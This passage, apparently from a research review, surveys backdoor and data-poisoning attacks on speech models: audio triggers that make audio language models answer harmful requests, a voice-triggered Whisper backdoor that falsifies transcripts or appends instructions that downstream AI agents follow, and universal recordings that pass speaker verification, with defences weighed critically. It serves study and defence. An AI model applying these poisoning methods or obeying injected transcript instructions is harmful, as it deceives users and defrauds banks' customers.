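Lin and colleagues infer from the results that the models' encoders are less sensitive to loudness than to timing and emotion, but they did not test the cause. Low sensitivity to loudness is plausible given how models represent sound. Turning up the volume multiplies the whole waveform by one number, which adds the same constant to every value in a log-mel spectrogram. Many systems adjust for loudness before or during processing, and recordings vary so much in volume that a model learns to ignore it. Cai and colleagues left loudness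 out of their study because they expected it to carry too little information for a good trigger.

Changing the speed alters the timing of every syllable, so the trigger is present throughout the request. Emotion changes pitch, energy and timing together. Accent also changes much of an utterance, but a good speech model has to recognize the same word in many accents, so training may teach the encoder to discard the differences. That would explain the low rates on the two Qwen models but not the 78.2% rate on MiniCPM-o.

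The ranking may also depend on the size of each change. Changes of speed and accent have no obvious common scale, so a stronger accent or a milder change of speed might have narrowed the gap.

Speed, emotion and noise also worked as triggers on three other collections of harmful requests, with average success rates above 90%. The accent trigger made little difference on AdvBench, one of the three. Its average success rate there was 53.0%, but the same models already answered nearly half of the requests without the trigger, refusing only 54.7%.

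Another defence, Fine-Mixing, blends the weights of the suspect model with those of a clean one. It removed the emotion backdoor completely from Qwen2-Audio and MiniCPM-o, and both models still refused every request without the trigger. The speed backdoor was harder to remove, with attack success rates of 65% and 94% after mixing. Qwen2.5-Omni largely stopped working after mixing and produced irrelevant replies, so its low attack success rates are little evidence that the defence worked.

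All these tests were digital, and none included listeners. Stealth matters less here than in a room with bystanders, because the person who activates the backdoor is the user making the request. The company that runs the model is the one that needs to notice. Ordinary safety tests in a normal voice would miss the backdoor, but repeating the same requests at several speeds and in several moods might well expose it.

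### Which component carries the backdoor

Fortier and colleagues studied where a backdoor resides in such a model. Their trigger is a 0.22-second typewriter click, an added sound rather than a transformation. They separately attacked transcription and the prediction of the speaker's emotion, gender and age. Emotion here is a prediction the attacker wants to change, not the trigger.

With 5% poisoning for transcription and 7.5% for the other tasks, the attack success rate across four encoders ranged from 51.8% (age, with wav2vec 2.0) to 99.4% (emotion, with Whisper's encoder). A single click was not enough for transcription, where the attacker wanted one fixed sentence as the output, so the researchers repeated it throughout the recording. A change of speed or pitch affects the whole recording, which may be an advantage in attacks on transcription, but this experiment did not test one.

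They then exposed some components to the poisoned data and kept the others clean. The language model's original weights stayed fixed, and only a small set of added weights, called an adapter, could be trained.

| What the attacker poisoned | Transcription | Emotion |
|---|---|---|
| All three components | 99.2% | 93.7% |
| Encoder only, others fixed and clean | 95.9% | 90.1% |
| Connector only, others fixed and clean | 59.0% | 85.3% |
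| Language-model adapter only, others fixed and clean | 0% | 57.1% |
| Encoder, with the others then trained on clean data | 0% | 63.5% |
| Connector, with the others then trained on clean data | 0% | 19.1% |
| Language-model adapter, with the others then trained on clean data | 0% | 17.2% |

The encoder is the only component that could carry both backdoors almost at full strength by itself, which makes sense because the later components get all their information about the recording from it. But a clean encoder does not protect the system. Both attacks still succeeded 91% of the time when a clean encoder was held fixed and the other two components were poisoned. Even an encoder trained without the click passes on enough information for the later components to detect it.

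The last three rows of the table most closely match the case where a developer downloads one poisoned component and builds the rest with clean data. In these rows, the backdoor mostly disappeared. With the poisoned encoder, the emotion attack still succeeded 63.5% of the time, but the attacks on transcription, gender and age failed. The 17% and 19% for the other components may largely be ordinary mistakes, because even a clean model names the wrong emotion almost 40% of the time.

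To see where the backdoor vanished, Fortier and colleagues compared embeddings of the same recordings with and without the click, using cosine similarity (1 is a perfect match). The similarity in the poisoned encoder's output was 0.62 for the transcription attack and between 0.77 and 0.87 for the others. A connector trained on clean data then removed most of this difference, raising the similarity to almost 1 for transcription, gender and age, but only to 0.93 for emotion.

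They hypothesize that the exception arises because emotion labels are ambiguous. Clean data clearly conflict with a transcript unrelated to the words spoken, but a voice labelled "fearful" might also pass for "angry", so the false association could survive clean training.

Training the connector and adapter on trusted data is a useful defence against a poisoned encoder, and developers have to train these parts anyway to build the system. It does not clean the encoder, which could still pass a backdoor to another project. Fortier and colleagues also did not test this defence on a trigger such as speed or mood, which may be harder to discard because the model needs some of that information for its normal work.

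Screening the training data is less reliable in these models. One common method splits the examples in the target class into two clusters, on the assumption that the poisoned ones will form their own. In the word recognizers that Cai and colleagues attacked, poisoned clips clustered together regardless of the word they contained. In the audio language model, which learns several tasks at once, the two clusters mostly separated men from women and left poisoned recordings mixed with clean ones. Using four clusters isolated the poisoned recordings, but the researchers found that number by trial and error, knowing which recordings were poisoned. A defender would have to guess both the number of clusters and which to delete.

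## One person's voice as the trigger

Triggers that raise the pitch, change the speed or convert the timbre require someone to alter the speech before the model receives it. Krčo and colleagues removed that step by training models to misbehave whenever one chosen person talks, so the attacker has nothing more to do once the model is in use. The attacker needs control of the model's fine-tuning and some public recordings of the target, who might be a politician, a chief executive or a journalist.

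Timbre triggers, such as the one in *VSVC* (2022), also use a selected speaker's voice, but software has to convert the speech to that voice. Ye, Mao and colleagues built a similar backdoor in *Fake the Real* (2023). In their tests, the selected speaker's own, unconverted speech never activated it, but speech converted to that voice did so 92% to 99.8% of the time. Speech converted to other voices rarely activated it, so the model had apparently learned to respond to the voice combined with traces left by the software.

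### Why a transcription model keeps the voice

Training doesn't require a transcription model to discard information about the speaker's voice, even though the same words should produce the same transcript whoever says them. Whisper's decoder writes the text from the encoder's embeddings, and training penalizes wrong words in the text but not unneeded information in the embeddings. Information about the voice may even help the model, because the same vowel has different frequencies when different people say it.

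A linear probe, a simple classifier trained on a model's embeddings, can show what information they contain. In *Beyond Transcription* (2025), Glazer, Segal-Feldman and colleagues found that probes on Whisper's encoder identified a speaker's gender 94.6% of the time and picked the right accent out of four 97.0% of the time. In *Heard but Not Heeded* (2026), a probe on the encoder's last layer distinguished seven speaking styles with about 83% accuracy, compared with 14% for guessing. Krčo and colleagues' probe distinguished one individual from other speakers with about 98% accuracy, but they ran it on models they had already backdoored, so the result is weaker evidence about Whisper without a backdoor.

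Information can be present in the embeddings without being prominent. In *Beyond Decodability*, Shen, Bentum and colleagues (2026) tried to reconstruct the embeddings of another speech model, wav2vec 2.0, from facts such as who was speaking and which speech sound they were making. After the model was trained to transcribe speech, a probe could still identify the speaker, but speaker identity explained very little of the embeddings. When the model was trained to identify speakers instead, identity explained almost all of the embeddings in the top layers.

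### The two phases

Phase 1 makes identity easier to read. For Whisper and for Parakeet, a transcription model from NVIDIA, Krčo and colleagues attach a small temporary classifier to the encoder, which has to name the speaker of each clip. The model trains on audiobook recordings of 251 readers and minimizes

loss = L(words) + λ · L(speaker)

L(words) measures errors in the transcript, L(speaker) measures errors in identifying the reader, and λ sets the balance between them. The speaker term trains the model to produce embeddings in which voices are easy to separate, while the word term preserves its transcription accuracy. The researchers then discard the classifier, which leaves the model with its original structure. The Qwen audio language models instead learn to output a speaker label for each clip. The readers do not include the target, because this phase only has to teach the model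 to distinguish voices in general.

Phase 2 trains the model to alter its output for one person's voice. The target's clips have false transcripts, while other people's clips keep their correct ones. Without the correctly transcribed clips, the model could learn to give everyone a false transcript.

The main target was the actor Judi Dench, because VoxCeleb2, a public collection of celebrity recordings, contains enough of her speech for both training and testing. The attack used two minutes of her real speech and 18 minutes from a voice-cloning program. All the test clips were real and came from separate recording sessions, so the model could not succeed just by recognizing a familiar microphone or room.

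Two minutes of real speech alone gave a success rate of 72.6% on Whisper-medium, and adding the cloned speech raised it to 90.2%. Increasing the real speech to four or six minutes made almost no further difference. Most public figures have two minutes of speech online, so the need for recordings protects few likely targets.

### How often it worked

In the simplest version, the model replaces whatever the target said with "I am hacked". The table gives averages over three training runs. FLEURS is a public set of test recordings that the attackers did not use in training.

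| Model | Attack success rate | False activations, other VoxCeleb2 speakers | False activations, FLEURS | Word error rate on FLEURS, original | Word error rate on FLEURS, backdoored |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whisper-medium | 90.2% | 1.7% | 0% | 6.69% | 13.24% |
| Parakeet | 97.0% | 0% | 0% | 9.2% | 10.29% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 3B | 77.4% | 3.8% | 26.12% | 5.87% | 30.92% |
| Qwen2.5-Omni 7B | 92.4% | 3.8% | 19.46% | 9.90% | 26.32% |

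The three Whisper runs varied widely around their average, with a standard deviation of 14.3 percentage points. Because no run can exceed 100%, this implies that two runs were at about 97% or higher and one was at about 74%. Parakeet varied much less, with a standard deviation of 1.3 points.

Dench was also an unusually easy target. When Krčo and colleagues repeated the attack on four other actors, the success rate ranged from 49.9% to 67.7% on Whisper-medium and from 38.1% to 80.8% on Parakeet. On the larger of the two Qwen models it averaged 20.5%, compared with 92.4% for Dench. The attack worked well across all four actors only on Whisper-large, where it averaged 86.8%. The researchers do not explain the difference, and the headline figures are a poor guide to results for an arbitrary target.

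Some of these models lose enough clean performance for a developer to notice that something is wrong. The smaller Qwen model replaced about a quarter of the FLEURS transcripts with "I am hacked", though this varied greatly between runs, and anyone who read a few of the transcripts would see the problem. These false activations also caused most of the rise in its word error rate, because nearly every word in a replaced transcript is wrong. Whisper had no false activations on FLEURS, so its extra errors are ordinary transcription mistakes. A developer who compared the two Whisper figures would see that the error had nearly doubled, but might blame careless fine-tuning. Parakeet's backdoor would be much harder to detect from its clean performance.

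Since the trigger is the speech itself, it reaches the model whenever the speech does. Adding noise at a signal-to-noise ratio of 10 decibels lowered the backdoor's success rate on Whisper-medium only to 81.4%. Limiting the sound to telephone frequencies lowered it to 53.2% on average, but the spread across runs implies that the backdoor almost never worked in one run and worked almost every time in another. The researchers added these distortions with software and did not test live speakers.

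### Reversed sentences and the one-phase control

The target would soon notice a transcript that reads "I am hacked". A subtler version reverses the meaning by adding or removing a "not", so "we will sign the contract" becomes "we will not sign the contract". The transcript stays fluent, and a reader who was not present has little reason to doubt it.

This is harder to learn, because the right false transcript depends on what the target says. Whisper-medium made the intended change in 35.0% of Dench's usable clips, compared with 3.4% for a model without the backdoor. Accuracy also fell further, with word error rate on FLEURS rising to 19.7%. In a third version, the backdoor appended an instruction to the target's transcript, and AI agents that received the transcript often followed the instruction.

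To see whether Phase 1 was necessary, Krčo and colleagues trained other copies of Whisper-medium for the same total time on the Phase 2 data alone. For the fixed phrase, the success rate was 84.9% with one phase and 83.5% with two. (The paper gives 90.2% elsewhere for what seems to be the same two-phase setup, so results from three runs are imprecise.) The two-phase model had a lower word error rate on ordinary audiobook speech, at 4.15% against 5.43%. It had no false activations in this comparison, while the one-phase model had a rate of 2.5%.

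Phase 1 mattered much more for reversed sentences. Without it, the success rate fell from 35.0% to 12.6%.

The two kinds of training also affected the encoder differently. After two-phase training, whether the speaker was the target explained 72% of the variation along the embeddings' main axis, compared with less than 1% after one-phase training. The researchers took 16 clips that triggered the backdoor only in the two-phase model and copied the output of one of that model's late encoder layers into the one-phase model. The one-phase model then gave the false transcript for 12 of the 16 clips. Copying in the other direction switched the backdoor off. This is good evidence that the two-phase backdoor depends on how the encoder represents the speaker, but 12 of 16 is not a general rate, because the researchers chose clips on which the models disagreed.

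However, the control does not isolate the effect of the speaker classifier, because Phase 1 also gives the model extra training in transcribing clean audiobooks. That training may explain part of its advantage on audiobook speech. A fairer comparison would keep the extra training and remove only the speaker term.

### Similar voices, relatives, imitators and clones

A backdoor meant for one person's voice must not respond to people who sound similar. Krčo and colleagues tested this with the 16 speakers whose voices a comparison model rated most similar to each target's, and with speakers of the same gender or accent. The backdoor for Michael Sheen's voice almost never responded to anyone else. The one for Naomi Watts's voice in Whisper-medium responded to 10.9% of clips from the 16 most similar speakers, ten of whom triggered it at least once.

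False activations can also be concentrated in a few people. On Whisper-large, all 22 false activations of the backdoor triggered by Dench's voice among speakers with her accent came from two people, who had 40 clips between them. Those two would find the system unusable, but an overall false-activation rate of about 7% might not alarm its owner. Measured similarity between voices did not reliably predict who would be affected.

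The researchers did not test siblings, but results from speaker verification suggest that siblings would activate the backdoor more often than strangers. *Kinship Verification Using Voice* (Mishra and Kinnunen, 2026) found that the best of three systems had an equal error rate of 5.26% for unrelated people and 9.83% for relatives, with siblings of the same gender especially easy to confuse. *Exploring the performance of automatic speaker recognition using twin speech* (Cavalcanti, da Silva and colleagues, 2024) studied ten pairs of identical male twins. The equal error rate was 10% to 20% within pairs, depending on clip length, and about 1% or less for unrelated men. A backdoored Whisper may not use the same cues as these systems, so these figures are not estimates of how often siblings would activate the backdoor.

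Impressionists have not been tested either, but they are probably less of a problem than twins. According to *Introduction to Voice Presentation Attack Detection and Recent Advances* (2019), imitators in one study raised their average match scores, but not above the target's own. In *Can We Use Speaker Recognition Technology to Attack Itself?* (2018), imitators scored well below the real target, and those whose natural voices were already close to the target's scored lower when they tried to imitate it. A good impression may copy the mannerisms people notice without reproducing the features a model measures.

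The backdoor might also miss its own target if illness changes that person's voice. Halpern, Tienkamp and colleagues (2024), in *Quantifying the effect of speech pathology on automatic and human speaker verification*, compared recordings of Dutch speakers before and after surgery for oral cancer, and found that verification got worse as the speech became more severely affected. A cold changes a voice much less. Deliberate changes can matter too. Kato (2026), in *A Geometry-Limited Identification Floor and Its Consequences for Voice-Clone Attribution*, cites a test of ten voice actors in which the equal error rate rose from 2.6% within one character style to 25.1% across styles. Nobody has tested such changes on a speaker-activated backdoor. An attacker who needs only one false transcript could succeed despite many misses.

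A cloned voice might also activate the backdoor, since most of the target speech in training was cloned. But Krčo and colleagues measured success only on real speech, and the two-phase encoder placed real and cloned speech in separate clusters. The effect of a clone made with a different program is even harder to predict. In Kato's tests with a general-purpose English voice-comparison model, 32% of clones of actors enrolled in the database failed to match the actor, and about half the clones of people outside the database wrongly matched someone in it.

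### Retraining the model or disguising the speaker

Voice activity detection cannot help when the trigger is a voice, so Krčo and colleagues tried further training on clean data, with two of the actors as targets. VoxPopuli is a collection of European Parliament speeches. The figures are attack success rates.

| Clean data used for further training | Whisper-medium, Dev Patel | Whisper-medium, Naomi Watts | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Dev Patel | Qwen2.5-Omni 3B, Naomi Watts |
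|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 55.4% | 66.4% | 41.8% | 50.9% |
| VoxPopuli | 2.3% | 0% | 19.2% | 45.7% |
| VoxCeleb without the target | 0% | 0% | 2.8% | 30.2% |
| VoxCeleb with the target | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

On Whisper, clean fine-tuning removed the backdoor even when the data included no speech from the target speaker, so a developer who adapts the model to a new task may remove it by accident. The backdoor in Whisper was therefore far more fragile than the siren backdoor in HuBERT, which lost most of its effect only after long training. On Qwen, reliable removal required correctly labelled speech from the target speaker, whom a defender would have to know or guess. People who use a downloaded model without further training remain exposed.

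The other defence, voice anonymization, alters each recording before the model receives it. Tomashenko, Miao and colleagues (2026), in *The Third VoicePrivacy Challenge*, describe a contest for systems meant to make a recording sound like a different speaker while keeping the words and the emotion. Krčo and colleagues tested two methods. McAdams shifts the frequencies that give a voice its character but preserves rhythm and intonation, while ASR-BN generates a new recording in another voice. McAdams cut the attack's success rate to between 3.4% and 12.9% across the two models and two targets, and ASR-BN cut it almost to zero.

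An attacker who expects anonymization can train the backdoor to work despite it. When the researchers added anonymized clips of the target, with false transcripts, to Phase 2, the success rate on anonymized speech rose to 74.0–99.1% for McAdams and 52.6–90.5% for ASR-BN. Specialists in anonymization already plan for such attackers. In the contest Tomashenko and colleagues describe, the attacker has the same anonymizer as the user and trains a speaker-verification system on its output.

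These adaptive results may overstate how well the attack works, because several of the rates are higher than those for the target's undisguised voice. The model may have learned to respond to the sound of anonymized speech as well as to the target. Krčo and colleagues do not report how often other people's anonymized speech activates the backdoor. If it did so often, the owner would soon notice. The attacker also has to guess which anonymizer the owner will use, and Krčo and colleagues did not test what happens when the guess is wrong.

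An organization worried that particular people might be targeted could also transcribe real recordings of them with both the downloaded model and a trusted original, then compare the results. A backdoor that outputs a fixed phrase would stand out immediately, and one that reverses a third of someone's sentences should show up within a few dozen clips. Public benchmarks are unlikely to reveal either one, because they rarely include the target's voice.

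## A recording that passes as any enrolled speaker

Many attacks on speaker recognition, including the one that used a meeting room's echo, are aimed at speaker identification, in which a model picks a name from a fixed list. A bank that checks a caller's voice uses speaker verification instead. The caller claims to be a particular customer, and the system decides whether the voice matches. That customer may have enrolled long after the model was trained, so an attacker who poisons the training data cannot know whom they will need to impersonate.

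### Training, enrolment and comparison

In the training stage, a network learns to turn recordings into embeddings, so that recordings of one person lie close together and recordings of different people lie far apart. In the enrolment stage, a new customer speaks a few sentences, and the system stores the average of their embeddings as a voiceprint:

v = (1/n) Σ f(xᵢ)

Here x₁ to xₙ are the customer's recordings and f is the trained network. In the comparison stage, a caller claims to be that customer and speaks a new sentence x. The system accepts the caller if

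s( f(x), v ) > T

where s is usually the cosine similarity of the two embeddings and T is the threshold. The network itself does not change when a customer enrols.

A fixed target label is of little use against this system. Poisoned data can train a network to label recordings that contain a certain tone as "speaker 40", but someone who enrols after training has no label to target. Yun and colleagues' siren attack made verification unreliable but didn't let the attacker choose whom to impersonate.

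An attacker could instead add the same trigger to recordings of every training speaker. The network would then have to place recordings with the trigger close to every speaker while keeping the speakers apart from each other. Zhai, Li and colleagues (2020), in *Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Verification*, expected this either to fail or to push all the speakers together, and they saw both outcomes. On TIMIT, a set of clean recordings of 630 people, the trigger never passed. On recordings from YouTube, it passed 99.5% of the time with one network, but the equal error rate rose from 12.0% to 21.1%, an increase that an owner would notice.

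### A different tone for each group of voices

Zhai and colleagues avoided the conflict by dividing the training speakers into 20 clusters of similar voices and giving each cluster its own faint tone. A customer who enrols later will probably sound like the speakers in one of the clusters, and that cluster's tone should then pass as the customer. The attacker does not know which cluster it is, so they have to play all 20 tones in turn.

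With 15% poisoning, at least one tone passed as the enrolled speaker in 45.0% to 63.5% of enrolments, across two networks and two datasets. On clean networks, the figure was at most 4.0%. The equal error rate rose by about one percentage point in three of the four cases. In the fourth it rose from 11.3% to 15.7%, which is hard to reconcile with the researchers' description of the rate as on par with the clean model's.

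Trying every tone takes time and many attempts. Guo, Chen and colleagues (2023), in *MASTERKEY*, estimate that 40 tones of six seconds each would take four minutes. A limit on failed attempts would stop most of these attacks. If exactly one of the 20 tones worked for each vulnerable customer, an attacker limited to three tries would get in about 10% of the time, rather than 63.5% with all 20.

### A voice near the centre of all voices

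Guo and colleagues replaced the tones with a single recording of speech in an artificial voice whose embedding is close to the average of many speakers' embeddings.

Suppose that a, b and c are the embeddings of three speakers, each a vector of length 1, and that every pair has cosine similarity ρ. Let m be their average. Then

cos(a, m) = √( (1 + 2ρ) / 3 )

and the result is the same for b and c. If the three vectors are mutually orthogonal, ρ is 0 and the average has a similarity of 0.58 with each speaker. If each pair has a similarity of 0.5, the figure is 0.82. With a threshold of 0.75, the average would pass as all three people in the second case and as none of them in the first.

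Larger groups are harder to cover. For n speakers the formula becomes √( (1 + (n − 1)ρ) / n ). With 900 speakers it gives 0.03 for orthogonal voices and 0.71, just short of the threshold, for voices with a pairwise similarity of 0.5. A central voice can therefore pass as almost everyone only if the model already scores different voices as fairly similar, or if poisoning pulls them closer to the centre.

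The attack has three steps:

1. The attacker runs recordings of many public speakers through a stand-in verification model and finds the embedding with the smallest average distance to all of them.
2. A generative network combines this embedding with the words of an ordinary sentence to produce a spectrogram of speech in the new voice.
3. Another network turns the spectrogram into sound. For attacks by phone, the attacker also simulates the distortion of a phone line in the copies used for poisoning, so that the model learns the sound it will later receive.

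The attacker then adds the recording to each training speaker's files under that speaker's name. A single tone used this way failed because the clean model placed tones far from all the speakers, and after poisoning the tone was close to only one of them. The central voice starts much closer to all the speakers, so the network has to move it less.

### 310 people the model had never heard

Guo and colleagues fine-tuned six existing models on poisoned data, in which the added recordings made up 15% of each training speaker's audio. They trained each model in two ways, either by comparing recordings with speakers' averages or by classifying speakers. They then enrolled 310 people whose speech was not in the poisoned data, and counted an attack as successful if the attack recording's similarity to a person's voiceprint exceeded 0.75.

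| Model | Success on the clean model | Success after comparison training | Success after classification training | Equal error rate: clean, comparison, classification |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| D-Vector | 0% | 100% | 100% | 4.8%, 5.7%, 10.6% |
| VGG-M | 52.2% | 87.5% | 100% | 9.4%, 8.5%, 11.2% |
| ResNet-50 | 4.7% | 78.3% | 75.5% | 6.4%, 8.7%, 9.3% |
| ResNet-34 | 0% | 72.4% | 74.1% | 7.8%, 6.8%, 9.1% |
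| AERT | 0% | 77.8% | 72.1% | 11.3%, 7.5%, 16.6% |
| ECAPA | 64.1% | 79.6% | 70.7% | 5.6%, 9.6%, 12.4% |

The paper's abstract gives a success rate of 100%, but only three of the twelve poisoned models reached it. The others ranged from 70.7% to 87.5%. Normal performance also suffered more than the researchers suggest. On ECAPA, for example, the equal error rate nearly doubled with one kind of training and more than doubled with the other.

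The recording already passed as 52.2% of the speakers on the clean VGG-M model and 64.1% on the clean ECAPA model. Nobody had tampered with those models, so the recording worked on them as an adversarial example rather than a backdoor trigger. On ECAPA, poisoning raised the success rate by only 15.5 or 6.6 percentage points.

The fixed threshold of 0.75 may be partly responsible. If a model gives most pairs of voices a high similarity, many ordinary strangers will also pass, and a well-run system would use a stricter threshold. Poisoning could also raise similarities between voices in general. The equal error rate would not reveal either problem, because it uses a different threshold for each model. Counting how many strangers pass at 0.75 would have been a useful control.

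Results at lower poisoning rates varied by model. On D-Vector, the success rate fell to zero when poisoning dropped below 9%. With 1% poisoning, ResNet-50 and AERT still accepted the recording about 40% of the time, compared with at most 4.7% before poisoning, which is good evidence of a real backdoor. On VGG-M, the rate varied between 43% and 87.5%, so some poisoned versions were no more vulnerable than the clean model.

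The attacker also needs access to many speakers' files. On D-Vector, the attack failed when fewer than 75% of the training speakers had poisoned recordings, although the other models could be attacked with a smaller share. The attack is therefore more practical for someone who publishes a whole dataset or a poisoned model than for a volunteer who contributes a few clips. A bigger dataset also helps the attacker. In a test on another model, poisoned data from 100 speakers let the recording pass as 201 of 921 enrolled people. Data from 300 speakers raised this to 862, and data from 400 raised it to all 921.

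The choice of sentence barely affected the success rate, which was between 98.4% and 100% on D-Vector across five different sentences. A model poisoned with one sentence also responded to others in the same artificial voice, so an attacker could produce whatever passphrase a bank asks for.

Guo and colleagues list success rates of 63.5% and 52.0% for the tone attack on two datasets, and 100% for their own attack on both. The tone attack figures match those Zhai and colleagues published, but Guo and colleagues list the 52.0% under the audiobook dataset when it came from the YouTube recordings. The comparison on the audiobook dataset is therefore unreliable.

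### Across a desk and down a phone line

The results so far come from digital tests. The researchers also tested the attack over the air by playing the recording through a loudspeaker to an iPhone 0.2 to 1 metre away and comparing what the phone recorded with the 310 voiceprints in four poisoned models. The success rate was mostly above 80% and hardly changed with distance. They did not test longer distances, partly because a loud recording would alert the owner of a device in the room.

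A phone call is a more natural setting for the attack because an automated system may be the only listener. The researchers played the recording into one phone during a call to another and ran the verification models on the audio received at the other end. The attack worked noticeably less well when the poisoned data did not include the simulated phone line. The paper gives the success rate with the simulation as 80% in one place and as an average of over 60% in another. The test used a real phone network but not a bank's system, which might check for synthetic speech or ask other questions.

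Someone listening to the training files would hear normal speech, which is less suspicious than a tone. But the same artificial voice would appear under hundreds of names, so anyone who compared files from different speakers or searched for duplicates could find it.

### Finding poison at the centre

In Guo and colleagues' tests, screening the training data by clustering caught all the tones but only 8% to 28% of the copies of the central voice, which lie among the real speakers.

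The proposed defence uses the artificial voice's central position. The defender runs all the training recordings through a clean model, averages the embeddings and removes any recording very close to the average, since a real voice should rarely be that close. In the example of many speakers with a pairwise similarity of 0.5, each real voice has a similarity of 0.71 with the average, while the artificial voice would have a similarity close to 1.

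In a test on 50 poisoned recordings and 2,500 clean ones from 50 speakers, the method removed every poisoned recording and no clean ones. The result is encouraging, but the attacker had not tried to evade the filter. A voice placed slightly off centre might get past it and still pass for many speakers, though probably fewer.

Filtering the training data also can't help a company that downloads a model someone has already poisoned. The company could instead compare each caller with a sample of other customers' voiceprints. A universal recording would match many customers, while a genuine caller should match only one. Guo and colleagues did not test this.

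### Making the attacker's own voice universal

*A Universal Identity Backdoor Attack against Speaker Verification based on Siamese Network* (Zhao, Du and colleagues, 2023) describes a backdoor that lets an attacker pass as any enrolled speaker using their own voice. The attack targets a Siamese network, which passes two recordings through identical copies of a model and compares the resulting embeddings. The attacker pairs their own voice with each other speaker's in the training data and labels each pair as the same person.

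Replacing some of other speakers' recordings with the attacker's gave a success rate of only 10% to 36%, because training pushed those speakers apart and pulled the attacker's recordings in different directions. A second method left each speaker's average embedding unchanged and added a term to the loss that drew the attacker's embedding towards each average. With a fixed set of the attacker's recordings, this method reached success rates of 92.0% on TIMIT and 87.4% on the YouTube recordings. Allowing any recording of the attacker lowered the rates to 91.0% and 74.8%.

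The equal error rate rose only slightly on TIMIT, from 4.3% to 4.5% with the fixed recordings, and rose from 12.0% to 14.4% on the YouTube set. The researchers counted an attack as successful if any of several recordings passed, so the success rate for a single attempt would be lower. The attacker also has to run the training, whereas the central voice requires only poisoned data. But the attacker can simply speak, without needing a recording that a caller-verification system might recognize as synthetic.

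### Padding, phase and clicks

Most research on backdoors in speaker recognition concerns identification, according to Cai, Zhang and colleagues (*Modulation-Based Backdoors*, 2026). They illustrate their own attack with a caller deceiving a bank, but in their experiments the attack makes a model choose one target speaker from those it was trained on. Such results do not show that an attacker could impersonate someone who enrols after training.

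In *Breaking Speaker Recognition with PaddingBack*, Ye, Yan and colleagues (2023) add a few hundredths of a second to the end of a recording, using either silence or samples copied from the same clip. Developers often pad recordings to a standard length, so the change looks routine. The researchers say the attack would need further training to work over the air. A system that cuts incoming audio into fixed-length pieces might also discard the padding.

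*Stealthy Backdoor Attack Against Speaker Recognition Using Phase-Injection Hidden Trigger* (2023) presents PhaseBack, which changes the phase of selected frequencies because people barely hear such changes. The delaying filter in *GDBack* also works by changing phase.

These triggers work on models that read spectrograms, even though spectrograms leave out phase. A phase change still shows up in a spectrogram if it moves sound from one frame to another. By the standard formula, the filter in *GDBack* delays the most affected frequency by about 12 milliseconds, slightly more than the usual 10-millisecond step between frames. This probably explains how the models detect it. A filter that reversed the delay cut the attack success rate from nearly 100% to 0.1%, but a defender would need to know the original filter. Random filters of the same type barely affected the attack.

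Published success rates for padding and phase triggers depend heavily on who ran the experiment. The ranges below are from digital tests of speaker identification.

| Trigger | Ye and colleagues, 10% poisoning | *GDBack*, 5% poisoning | Cai and colleagues, 5% poisoning |
|---|---|---|---|
| Padding | 98.8% to 99.9% | 25.6% to 83.0% | Not tested |
| PhaseBack | 98.7% to 99.5% | 65.3% to 99.1% | 63.2% to 86.2% |

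The lower poisoning rate may account for some of the gap. But Ye and colleagues also tried rates from 2% to 10% and found little change above a certain rate. Researchers may also set up their own attack more carefully than the ones they compare it with, which would be a reason to trust replications more than original results.

Fortier, Joshi and colleagues tested both tasks in *Multi-Target Backdoor Attacks Against Speaker Recognition* (2025). Their triggers are short clicks from everyday objects such as pens and keyboards, placed at random points in the speech. Each click makes the model name a different target speaker. With clicks as loud as the average speech, the success rate was 97.5% for one target and averaged 75.4% for 20 targets and 66.0% for 50. Clean accuracy fell by only about one percentage point with 50 targets. The model rarely confused one click with another, but success rates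 for individual clicks ranged from 50.3% to 93.2%.

For verification, the victim was not in the training data, so Fortier and colleagues used the most similar training speaker as a substitute target. The attack succeeded more than 90% of the time for several victims when they picked the 20 closest pairs, but the success rate was mostly below 20% when they reused targets chosen in advance. Even with 5,994 training speakers, most victims' closest match had a similarity of only 0.50 to 0.70. The attacker also has to know who the victim is and have a recording of their voice to find the match.

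They report that Zhai and colleagues' clusters of voices did not work on this larger dataset either. This result is a reason for caution about the central voice, which Guo and colleagues tested mainly on people reading sentences in good recording conditions. A model trained on thousands of people in varied conditions may separate voices better, which would make it harder for one central voice to pass as many speakers.

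### Voice checks at banks in 2026

In 2023, Guo and colleagues listed HSBC, Chase, three other US financial institutions and the phone company Verizon as users of voice verification. They also named Amazon, whose Voice ID service identified callers to other companies' call centres. AWS's *Use real-time caller authentication with Voice ID in Connect Customer* gives May 20, 2026 as the date support for the service ends.

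Biometric Update's *Amazon to end support for voice biometrics, recommends Pindrop* quotes a consultant who blames Amazon's withdrawal on the company's lack of expertise and investment, so the withdrawal does not mean that voice verification had stopped working. ValidSoft, a competing supplier, says that Microsoft has also announced the end of its Nuance Gatekeeper voice products.

Some banks still offer the check. The Financial Ombudsman Service's *DRN 6253088* describes a complaint showing that the British bank Halifax offered voice recognition to eligible customers in November 2025. The Irish bank AIB's undated page *What is Voice ID?* describes a similar service and tells customers to say "My Voice is my Password". Guo and colleagues use almost the same sentence as an example of what their artificial voice could say. In the US, Piedmont Advantage Credit Union's *PACU to Implement Voice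 ID Authentication Soon!* announced plans to launch voice recognition at the beginning of 2026, replacing passwords and security questions. These sources don't show how many customers depend on the technology or whether a voice match alone is enough to move money.

Banks' immediate concern is voice cloning. PYMNTS's *Banks Rethink Identity Checks as AI Fakes Voices and Faces* (2026) describes how hard it is to establish trust when AI can imitate a customer's voice, face and behaviour. *The voice fraud threat to banking* (Goldstein and Sattar, 2026) cites a finance worker who transferred $25 million after a call in an AI-generated copy of a chief financial officer's voice. That call fooled a person, so it does not show how often a clone would get past verification software.

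For most criminals, cloning a voice is probably easier than planting a backdoor. Cloning requires a recording of the victim, which is often available online, but no access to the bank's model or training data. Clones don't always match their target, as Kato's tests showed, but a criminal can try again with another recording or another customer.

A backdoor becomes more attractive to someone who supplies data or models to many companies, or who wants to attack customers whose voices aren't in any public recordings. One recording could work against thousands of accounts, whereas voice cloning requires a sample from each victim. The attacker would still need the customers' names and any other details the bank asks for.

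Detectors of synthetic speech may protect against both the universal recording and voice clones, since software generates both. Singal (2026), in *Deepfake defense draws new capital as voice detection checks near 5.5B*, reports a $25 million investment in Modulate, a voice company working on this kind of defence, and a forecast of nearly 5.5 billion voice detection checks a year by 2028. A detector would not stop Zhao and colleagues' attacker, who speaks live in their own voice. Comparing the caller with other customers' voiceprints could expose that attack too, because the voice would match far too many of them.

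## Detecting triggered audio while a model is running

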